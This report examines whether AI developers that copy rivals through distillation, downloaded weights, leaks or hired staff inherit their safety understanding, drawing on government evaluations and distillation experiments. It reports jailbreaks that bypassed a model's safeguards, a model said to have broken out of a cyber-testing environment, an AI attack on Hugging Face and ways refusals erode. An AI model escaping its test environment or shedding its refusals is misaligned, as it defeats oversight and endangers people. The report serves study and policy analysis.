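# Do fast-following AI developers inherit the originators' safety understanding?

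## Fast followers and what is meant by safety understanding

A fast follower in artificial intelligence is a developer that reaches a capability soon after another developer, largely by drawing on that developer's work. Such copying is common because competitors can train on the original model's answers, start from its parameters if they have been released, or follow published and leaked accounts of how it was trained. The follower may or may not also gain the originator's knowledge of the dangers. Officials, buyers and independent testers now have to judge whether it has, often without having met the company's staff.

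Suppose a company trains a model on a stronger model's answers. When a user asks the copy outright for a program that would shut down a hospital's computers, it refuses in nearly the same words the original would have used. If nobody at the company can explain why the model refuses, say what rewording would get past the refusal, or predict whether the refusal will survive the next round of training, then the company does not understand the refusal and may not notice if it disappears.

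Some models do refuse only a narrow range of harmful requests. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, reports that the Beijing company's model refused most hacking requests that were openly malicious but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working software exploit step by step. Results like these cannot show whether Z.ai's engineers knew about the gap.

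### Terms

The originator of a capability is the developer that reached it first and so encountered its hazards first. A company can be the originator in one field and a follower in another.

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The technique itself is legitimate. According to *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission, which Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of doing.

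A recipe is the written account of the data, architecture, settings and order of steps used to train a model. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (its "weights") anyone can download and alter. The weights do not include the recipe. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. A developer that builds on released weights therefore gets the result of many decisions about data, usually without a full record of them.

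Safeguards are measures against harmful use. Model-level safeguards, such as refusal, are trained into the model. System-level safeguards, such as filters on questions and answers, account monitoring and bans, surround it. The difference matters most once weights are public. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a developer can then no longer apply monitoring, filters and bans to every copy, and anyone who holds the weights can often undo refusal training easily. A student model does not receive the teacher's system-level safeguards either, because a filter is separate software that stays on the originator's servers.

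### What a follower can inherit

Safety understanding is knowing what can go wrong, why each precaution exists, and when that precaution will stop working. A model's good behavior doesn't prove that its developer has this knowledge. People often conflate three things under the word "safety", and a follower can inherit any one of them without the others.

Safe behaviour in the product is the most visible part of safety understanding. It covers what the model refuses, how it handles a dangerous request that is worded innocently, and whether an instruction planted in an email can hijack it. Outsiders can measure all of this without the developer's help.

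Developers also have written procedures, such as test protocols, criteria for releasing a model, and incident plans. A follower can quickly adopt the procedures an originator has published. Running them well takes longer, and readers can't tell from the document alone whether a company runs them well.

People's know-how and know-why are the hardest parts of safety understanding to see. Know-how is the skill of carrying out a precaution. Much of it is tacit, meaning that people hold it as judgement and have never fully written it down. Know-why is knowledge of the reason for a design choice. Suppose a written procedure requires staff to block any chemistry question that a filter scores above 0.7. The engineer who chose that threshold knows which attacks got through when it was 0.8, and knows that 0.7 suited one particular model. If the company replaces the model but keeps the rule, the threshold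 may be wrong, and it takes someone with the engineer's knowledge to see why.

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, which appeared in August 2026, shows how different one developer can look on procedure and on behaviour. On procedure, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. On behaviour, the company told the press that it screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained the model to reject malicious tasks, according to the summary in ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Of these protections, only the training is built into a downloaded copy, so whoever runs that copy can leave out the screening and monitoring.

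On know-why, Z.ai wrote in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up the later stages of training. A critic could take that as a sign that Z.ai lacked the understanding it needed, but it could equally be candour that other companies would have edited out. The remark establishes that the forecast was wrong. To judge Z.ai's understanding, an evaluator would have to ask its staff what they had expected, why they had expected it, and what they changed afterwards.

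### How far behind the followers are

CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. It had tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). The research group Epoch AI, using its own index of general capability, found that the best open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026.

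*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a newer estimate, dated 3 December. For each leading open-weight model, it counts the days between that date and the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched its score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights were released a month earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

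Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, followers are further behind the originators' in-house models than behind the models originators sell. The date of a score also doesn't show how a developer reached it, so Ergo's position is not evidence that Amazon copied anyone.

The measured lag also depends a good deal on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. CAISI also found a wider gap on a private test. GLM-5.2 scored 75.3 against 87.1 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and 41.7 against 60.7 on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has kept private. Models can do better on public tests because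 their developers prepared for them or because the questions leaked into the training data, so a buyer with an unusual task should plan on the longer lag.

Estimates of how far followers lag in hacking ability conflict. AISI put the lag of open-weight models at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of a kind that Anthropic had announced as a first in its Claude Mythos Preview only five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cited a similar finding when it concluded that the assumption of a safe six-month lead "no longer holds" in cybersecurity.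 Yet Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability. The estimates conflict partly because they differ on what counts as catching up. A follower can acquire one alarming skill while its average over many tests still trails, and that one skill may be what matters to someone defending a bank.

Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows this unevenness. By Raschka's method it was 95 days behind at release, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the scores on one exploit-building benchmark as 32.2 percent against 76.2 percent, and suggests a reason. If Moonshot trained on Claude's public answers, it would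 have collected few on advanced hacking, because Anthropic's filters block such questions. This is conjecture, but if it is right, an originator's safeguards can limit what a follower's model can do without teaching the follower anything about safety.

With a lag of three to eight months, an originator also has little time to find out how its precautions fail, and to tell others, before the next developer has the same capability. Some failures will appear only after many months of use.

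### The claim and the objections to it

Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that models built through illicit distillation are "unlikely to retain" the safeguards that American companies build to keep their models from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. It says the three laboratories targeted reasoning, tool use and coding. Its reasoning is presumably that answers on those subjects contain few examples of when to refuse, and that distillation does not copy the filters around Claude.

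The strongest form of the claim goes beyond what Anthropic wrote by applying to developers as well as their products. On this view, a developer that copied the capability skipped the experiments and embarrassing failures that taught the originator what its safeguards were for. It therefore lacks both the safeguards and the knowledge it would need to rebuild them or notice that they are missing.

Anthropic's February post contains no measurements of the safeguards in any distilled model. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the same post to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The claim may still be true, but it needs evidence from elsewhere. In September, Anthropic published measurements by Fasano and colleagues, who used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. But GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, was not among the three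 laboratories accused in February, so these results show weak safeguards without linking them to distillation.

One objection is that followers can learn from the originator's published mistakes without having the same accidents. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, and four months later Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told the press that, to their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai may have learned from Anthropic's experience, but the sequence is equally consistent with copying a procedure. To tell which happened, an observer would need to know what Z.ai looked for during the delay and what finding would have stopped the release.

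Others hold that the gaps reflect choice, not ignorance. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's scores on two hacking benchmarks and released the weights anyway, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. A company that publishes such scores knows roughly what its model can do. The House committees go further and describe open-weight release as a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. This objection has the largest practical consequences of any, because teaching only helps a developer that doesn't understand the risk. If a developer understands it and prefers the market share, a regulator has to work on its incentives.

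The last objection is that originators do not fully understand the risks either, so there may be less to inherit than the claim supposes. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that researchers said in August 2026 that Kimi K3 had broken out of a cyber-testing environment, and that similar breaches had already occurred at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The Decoder mentions an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Comparing a follower with an originator assumed to have every risk under control would be unfair to the follower. It would also mislead buyers, who might conclude that the original product is safe because the copy is worse.

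### Who has to make the judgement

Government testers such as CAISI and AISI examine the model but seldom meet the people behind it. Regulators and negotiators may get to question those people. Companies that build on a follower's model have the least evidence to judge by and are often the most exposed. For their investigation, the House committees sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees found that much of the American use of Chinese open-weight models is hard to track because anyone can adapt a model, rename it and distribute it inside another product. A firm that hosts such a model on its own servers also becomes responsible for system-level safeguards, so its staff need some of the understanding they are looking for in the developer.

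Judging whether a follower has inherited the originator's safety understanding starts with how it caught up, whether safe behaviour survives that route, how much there was to learn, and how much the follower could absorb. The records of copied weapons, generic medicines and later aircraft makers then give a rough idea of what to expect. The next steps are to test the released model, examine the follower's own safety work and the reasons for any gaps in it, and finally consider how to pass on the missing knowledge.

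## Find out how the follower caught up

A developer that wants to match a rival can read the rival's papers, train on its model's answers, download its weights, use leaked or stolen material, or hire its staff. Most followers combine several of these with their own research. An assessor should find out the mix early, because a company that started from another developer's finished model has had fewer chances to learn what goes wrong in training than one that worked from a published description.

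### What each route carries

| Route | Capability | Safe behaviour in the product | Written procedures | Know-how and know-why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | The method; the follower still needs data, chips and skill | None until the follower trains it in | Whatever the originator publishes | Some stated reasons, little about failures |
| A rival model's outputs | Selected skills, such as coding | Possibly some, if the answers include refusals | None | Almost none |
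| Downloaded weights | Nearly everything the released model can do | Whatever the originator trained in, until someone removes it | Only the documents that come with the release | Little |
| Leaked recipes or weights | The method from a recipe, the whole model from weights | None from a recipe; from weights, as with a download | Only if the leak includes them | Some, if the leak includes internal discussion |
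| Hired staff | Methods each person worked on | None directly, but staff can help rebuild it | What they remember and can adapt | The most of any route, within each person's speciality |

A published recipe describes the version that worked and usually leaves out the failed runs, the rejected designs and the reasons for particular thresholds. For example, a paper may report that the team stopped safety training after 2,000 steps. A reader can copy that number without learning that a longer run made the model refuse ordinary medical questions.

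The early copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 show how much a follower had to rediscover. OpenAI described the model in a paper in May 2020 but did not release the weights. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective, built smaller open versions, and in May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, which matched GPT-3 in size. Meta also published its team's logbook, which has more than a hundred pages recording crashes, restarts and mid-run changes of settings. The GPT-3 paper contains no comparable record. On a standard test, Meta's model produced toxic text more often than GPT-3 did, so following the published method did not reproduce GPT-3's behaviour.

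Copying has sped up since then. Katrina Mulligan of OpenAI said at a conference in June 2025 that the company had told US officials it was four to six months ahead of its competitors before it released its first reasoning model. DeepSeek caught up five months later, according to The Washington Times (2025). DeepSeek then published the weights of its model, R1, and a paper about it, which gave other followers a method to copy.

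*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes four ways to train on a rival's outputs. A follower can have the stronger model write practice problems and solutions, or get it to reveal its step-by-step reasoning and train on that. It can also use the stronger model to remove errors from existing data, or to grade its own model's attempts during reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. In each case the follower receives text or scores, but not the originator's reasons for making the model answer that way.

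Although distillation cannot copy a whole model, as Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, it lets a developer speed up or skip certain phases of its own work. This saves money, but the follower's staff learn less from the phases they skip. For instance, a team that uses Claude as its grader may never find out how its own grader would have failed.

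A follower gets more from a model's weights than from its outputs. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on the forum 4chan. These models were raw text predictors without refusal training, so anyone who downloaded them got capability without safeguards. Stanford researchers soon combined weights and outputs by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model, for less than $600. They called the result Alpaca and took its public demonstration down within days, partly because their content filters were inadequate. Meta released the next generation, Llama 2, for anyone to download that July. Many developers now publish weights, so a follower rarely needs a leak to get a good starting model.

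Leaks and thefts still matter for the knowledge that companies don't publish. Toner told the senators that an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023 and took details of how the company develops its technology. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories. Internal messages can include the reason for a decision when the published paper doesn't, but a thief can't ask the people who wrote them to explain further.

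A new employee can answer follow-up questions. Toner said that researchers who change jobs frequently carry technical secrets between companies in their heads, and that these secrets are often no more than a few sentences long. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI, where several had worked on GPT-3. But a company gains only what each recruit knew, and an engineer who made training runs faster may never have seen the tests for bioweapons questions.

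Court cases give an assessor limited help in working out what knowledge moved with staff. Elon Musk's company xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through former xAI employees. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 15 June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced the engineer Xuechen Li to misappropriate secrets, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* adds that xAI may not amend its complaint again. The judge ruled on what xAI could plausibly allege about OpenAI's conduct, not on how much general skill the departing staff took with them.

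### What the American accusations establish

Anthropic published the fullest company account of output copying in February 2026. It said that three Chinese laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax conducted over 13 million of them, aimed at coding and tool use. Moonshot conducted 3.4 million, which also covered data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek sought reasoning, the grading of answers against a rubric, and censorship-safe versions of politically sensitive questions in its 150,000.

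In a letter of 10 June, which Reuters saw, Anthropic attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges, made between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies wrote that the copying began in late 2024 or earlier and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

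Neither Anthropic nor the agencies list safety training among the targets. The detected effort therefore went into commercially useful skills, which fits Anthropic's claim that distilled models are unlikely to keep its safeguards. The firms could still have done safety work themselves or learned from published papers. They could also have copied some safe behaviour unintentionally. Some categories in the advisory, such as "supervised fine-tuning optimization", are broad enough to include almost any kind of answer, and a follower that collects millions of answers will collect some refusals. Experiments would be needed to find out whether a student model learns from them.

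The advisory's evidence is weakest on DeepSeek. It lists twelve American models that it says DeepSeek took data from to train R1 and V3, and it dates the copying to between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least eight of the twelve models came out later. Claude 3.7 appeared in February 2025, the two Gemini 2.5 previews in March and April, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in late September, after the advisory's own dates for the copying.

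These eight models cannot have contributed to the original R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of both models during 2025, and the agencies may have meant those, but they describe R1 as a model "released in early 2025" and mention no update. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps a smaller GPT-4 variant on the list are old enough to have been used for the January release. The list is therefore better evidence of what DeepSeek was doing later in 2025 than of how it made its breakthrough. The broader accusation also has other support. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested outputs.

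The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, but timing also limits what that data could have contributed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on 24 June that Anthropic had shut off Fable 5 for all users about two weeks earlier because of US export controls. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Moonshot could have collected data before the shutdown or after access returned, and followers can move quickly. Anthropic reported that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Data gathered so late could have refined K3 in the last stages of training, but it is unlikely to have shaped the large base model.

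Sources disagree about how much the followers depended on distillation. The agencies call it the "critical core" of the six firms' development. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be even the main factor and describes Chinese engineers as innovative. CNAS, which regards distillation as a serious strategic threat, concedes that outsiders can't measure its contribution. An analyst would have to train the same model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars.

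The published figures give a rough check. CNAS cites an estimate that Anthropic's 16 million exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used for R1's supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates good answers. But DeepSeek made less than 1% of those exchanges, which at the same rate per exchange would be roughly 1.4 billion to 3.8 billion tokens, less than the fine-tuning set. Anthropic could count only what it detected on its own service, so the true amount may be much larger. Still, the public numbers are stronger evidence of heavy dependence at MiniMax or Alibaba than at DeepSeek.

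### The Chinese reply and the American followers

China's commerce ministry has both denied the copying and defended it. In July, when American officials accused Moonshot over K3, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that the practice is widespread in both countries, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, from CSET, the Georgetown centre that Toner leads. In September, China called the advisory's accusations "groundless" and a case of double standards, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Says US Accusations of AI Theft Are 'Groundless'* (2026). In the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) gives the ministry's fuller argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere commonly use. Chen and Li also object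 that the advisory provided no evidence.

That objection has some force, because the advisory names models and skills but reproduces no logs that an outsider could check. In its argument about common practice, however, the ministry responds to the charge that distillation is wrong without settling whether it happened. DeepSeek has addressed that question more directly. It told the referees of its R1 paper, which Nature published in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though it acknowledged that the web pages in its training data could contain AI-written text.

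The ministry is right that American companies do this too. Musk was asked under oath on 30 April 2026 whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models. He first replied that AI companies generally do so and then, when the lawyer pressed him, said "Partially", according to Bernama's *Musk Says OpenAI 'partially' Used To Train X-AI Models* (2026). His answer establishes that xAI used distillation, but not which of its models benefited or by how much.

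Other American followers draw on Chinese models. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its agent Composer 2, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, released in July. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights, so these cases differ legally from the use of fraudulent accounts. But permission matters less for safety understanding than being able to ask the originator questions, which neither an open licence nor a fraudulent account allows.

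Inkling also shows that a follower can catch up by more than one route at once. The agencies say that Moonshot used GPT-4o's outputs to train Kimi K2, the forerunner of K2.5. If so, some of Inkling's training data may descend indirectly from an OpenAI model, through Moonshot's models, and nobody at Moonshot could have told Thinking Machines why GPT-4o answered as it did. But Mira Murati, the founder of Thinking Machines, was previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, so an assessor who looked only at the data would underestimate what the company might know.

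### How an assessor can establish the route

The developer should have a record of every model whose weights or outputs went into its own, including when and at what stage of training each was used. An assessor should ask for this record and check it against public release dates, which is how to find the problem with the DeepSeek list. A buyer can require the record in the contract. A developer that cannot produce one may not know what its model inherited.

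If both models' weights are public, engineers can compare them directly. A lightly adapted copy has parameters very close to the original's, though long retraining makes them less similar. A shared architecture is much weaker evidence of copying. Kimi K2 uses nearly the same design as DeepSeek V3, which DeepSeek had published, but Moonshot trained its own weights.

When a follower copies a model through its outputs, the originator holds the best evidence. CNAS groups this evidence into what the user asks, who pays, where the traffic comes from and how it behaves over time. Anthropic, for example, matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Regulators can ask to see these records, but there will be gaps, because cloud companies that resell the models promise their customers privacy and Chinese relay services known as transfer stations mix many customers' requests.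 SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from another Washington policy group, warns that a relay's presence alone does not prove that every customer is distilling. It also treats the counts of exchanges as allegations by the providers. A firm that no provider has accused may have avoided detection.

A model's behaviour is a poor guide to its origin. A model may identify itself as ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or because the web contains many of them. CNAS notes that Chinese models score closer to American ones in science and programming than in abstract puzzles, which is consistent with distillation but equally consistent with a decision to focus scarce resources on useful skills.

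A follower's progress after it loses access to an originator's models is more informative. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If an originator closes a follower's accounts and the follower's next model falls well behind, the follower probably depended on that access, unless it lost chips or key staff at the same time.

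An assessor can interview the follower's engineers to learn how much of the work the follower did itself. The assessor can ask them to describe a failed training run, show the log from that week and explain what they changed. Engineers hired from elsewhere may have to withhold details of a former employer's work, but they can talk freely about failures at their current company. A team that trained a large model itself will have plenty of failures to describe, as Meta's team did with OPT-175B.

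## Check whether safe behaviour survives distillation

A model trained on a rival's outputs may or may not learn to refuse the requests that the rival's model refuses. That depends on which prompts the follower used, which answers it kept, which model it started from and how it trained that model afterwards. Companies seldom publish these details, so the best evidence comes from experiments on small open models, which researchers can test before and after distillation.

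### Two ways to train a student

The developer sends prompts to the teacher, collects the answers and throws out the unusable ones. It then adjusts the student's parameters until the student responds much as the teacher did. The developer can use the teacher's written answers alone or add the probabilities the teacher assigned to possible next tokens.

To train on written answers, the developer gives the student a prompt and part of the teacher's answer, and the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. It does so by reducing the cross-entropy loss:

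$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ in the teacher's answer, $y_{<t}$ is all the tokens before it, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer. $q_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the teacher's token, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The loss is zero if the student gives every token in the answer a probability of 1, and it grows as those probabilities fall.

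Matching probabilities requires more access to the teacher. A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary before it picks one, and a student can learn from the whole list. Here the developer reduces the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{KL}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})\,\log\frac{p(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

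$V$ is the vocabulary, $v$ is a token in it, and $p$ is the probability the teacher assigns to $v$. The other symbols mean the same as before.

Suppose a user asks for ransomware. The teacher gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.7 as the first word of its answer, "Sure" 0.2 and everything else 0.1, while the student gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the teacher writes "Sorry", the cross-entropy loss on that word is −log 0.2, or about 1.61. The KL divergence is 0.7 log(0.7/0.2) + 0.2 log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.63. Both losses push the student towards "Sorry", but only the KL divergence uses the teacher's probabilities, which show that the teacher had some tendency to comply.

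A follower that distils a rival's closed model usually has only the model's written answers to train on. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, could not match the output probabilities of OpenAI's o1-mini because OpenAI does not reveal them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can calculate its probabilities.

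### Why refusals drop out

Coding prompts rarely lead to refusals, and the developer's filters will probably discard any that occur, because a refusal contains no working code.

An example with invented rates shows how few refusals might survive. Suppose a developer sends a teacher model a million coding prompts, the teacher refuses one in 1,000, and the developer keeps only the answers that pass automatic tests. If the tests wrongly pass 2% of the 1,000 refusals, 20 remain. If a refusal has 50 tokens and an ordinary answer has 1,000, those 20 refusals supply 1,000 tokens out of roughly a billion. A loss averaged over all tokens would give them about a millionth of the weight. Even with no filter, refusals would supply only one token in 20,000.

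Broader data gave a different result in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained models of 1.5 billion to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, much of it from conversations that users had posted online. The copies mostly learned to sound like ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, but the largest copy's score on a test of factual questions fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. The same model scored 27 when the researchers trained it on ChatGPT's answers to questions like those in the test.

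The copies also produced less toxic text than the models they started from, because they learned to decline questionable requests as ChatGPT does. The conversations they were trained on included ChatGPT's refusals, although nobody had set out to collect them.

Since then, it has become much easier to copy a model's abilities. Followers start from stronger base models, and many teacher models write out their reasoning for the student to imitate. *OpenThoughts* (2025), from a project that publishes training recipes, describes OpenThinker3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned mathematics, coding and science from the answers of a 32-billion-parameter teacher. The student averaged 55.3 across twelve tests, against the teacher's 64.2. Copied abilities can still be brittle. A larger OpenThinker model went from nearly always right to nearly always wrong when the researchers varied the details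 of a simple puzzle.

OpenThinker3-7B started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already had refusal training, and was then trained on data with no safety examples. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the original model gave a fully harmful answer 14.5% of the time and OpenThinker3-7B did so 55.5% of the time. Two earlier OpenThinker models did so 36.8% and 42.8% of the time, so the rate rose with each generation as the models got better at reasoning.

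### Harmless data can erode refusals

A teacher that refuses well doesn't necessarily prevent this loss. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) took a larger and a smaller refusal-trained model from each of the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They trained the smaller models on about 15,000 ordinary instructions, giving equal weight to the dataset's reference answers and the larger model's probabilities.

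They also varied the prompt template, which is how software formats a conversation for the model. A chat template marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends, while a plain one omits these markers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each student answered on the test where distillation with chat markers did the most damage. The last column shows students trained on the reference answers without a teacher.

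| Student and test | Before training | Distilled, chat markers | Distilled, plain text | No teacher, chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 39.8 | 29.8 | 22.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 51.4 | 19.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 30.8 | 17.8 | 31.9 |

Gemma and Qwen lost about as much safe behaviour when trained without a teacher as with one. Much of the damage therefore comes from further training on harmless material, which can also affect a developer that never copied anyone. Only Llama did clearly worse on its test with a teacher.

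The effect of the template is harder to explain. Budathoki and colleagues attribute it mainly to the student's format, but their figures suggest that it depends on both the teacher and the student using chat markers. When only one of them did, Llama and Gemma stayed within about two percentage points of their original scores. The researchers also examined the direction inside the models that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Gemma, this direction barely moved after plain-text distillation (a similarity of 0.99 to the original, where 1 means no change), but with chat markers the similarity fell to 0.53.

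Two followers could therefore train on the same bought data in different formats and end up with very different refusal rates. They would not learn of this risk from a recipe that leaves out the format. The experiment is limited because the students were small and the researchers trained a small add-on to each model (low-rank adaptation, or LoRA) instead of changing all its parameters.

### Copying refusals on purpose

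A developer that knows about this problem might train on a strong teacher's refusals. Zhang and colleagues tried this by recording o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and training three student models on those answers. On 3,150 other prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time, but the students gave them more often after training than before. Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6% and Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%. Llama-3-8B's rose from 12.5% to 13.9%, a change small enough to be chance.

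The researchers suspected that the teacher's more elaborate answers were the cause. About a third of the answers neither simply refused nor simply helped, but did something in between, such as discussing a controversial piece of history or steering a role-play away from danger. A careful model can handle such cases, but a student that copies the wording may learn to engage with the topic without learning where to stop.

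When the researchers removed these borderline answers and trained again, Llama's unsafe rate fell to 5.9% and Qwen's to 4.0%, both lower than before any training. Gemma's rate was still higher than before training, at 12.0%. This was a preliminary test, and the smaller training set may explain part of the improvement. Llama and Qwen also got worse at school mathematics problems, with or without the borderline answers.

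A developer could therefore pay for thousands of excellent refusals, train its model on them, and end up with a model that is easier to misuse. It would find this out only if it ran the right test afterwards.

Copying refusals can work well when developers have more access to a suitable teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke the refusals of three models by mixing harmful examples into their training. The damaged models answered about 62% of harmful requests. The researchers then trained each model to match its undamaged version's probabilities on harmful prompts, and used a second teacher to preserve its skill at database queries. Under each model's usual chat format, the rate of harmful answers fell to 2–8%, close to the original rates. Followers of a closed rival are in a weaker position because they can't see the teacher's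 probabilities and have no earlier, safe version of their own model unless they built one.

Training on refusals from an unrelated model can also improve safety, but it can weaken reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that a small model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 improved by 14.3 percentage points on safety tests after training on safety data from a Qwen model. When the Qwen model was trained on safety data from the distilled model, it lost 22.6 points on reasoning.

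Students may also learn to imitate refusals without learning the judgement behind them. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) studied a Llama model distilled from R1 and found that, for some prompts, the first sentence of its written reasoning settled whether it would refuse. Two first sentences with similar meanings could consistently lead to opposite outcomes. The decision developed more gradually in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The paper suggests distillation as one possible cause, because the student imitates finished reasoning instead of working out its own. If that is right, a tester who tries only one wording could easily misjudge such a model.

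### Traits that pass over unasked

A student can sometimes learn traits that its training examples don't visibly contain. Alex Cloud and colleagues found this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a teacher that it loved cats, had it continue lists of random numbers, and deleted any answer that contained anything except numbers. They then trained a student on the remaining answers. The student became much more likely to say cats when asked for its favourite animal.

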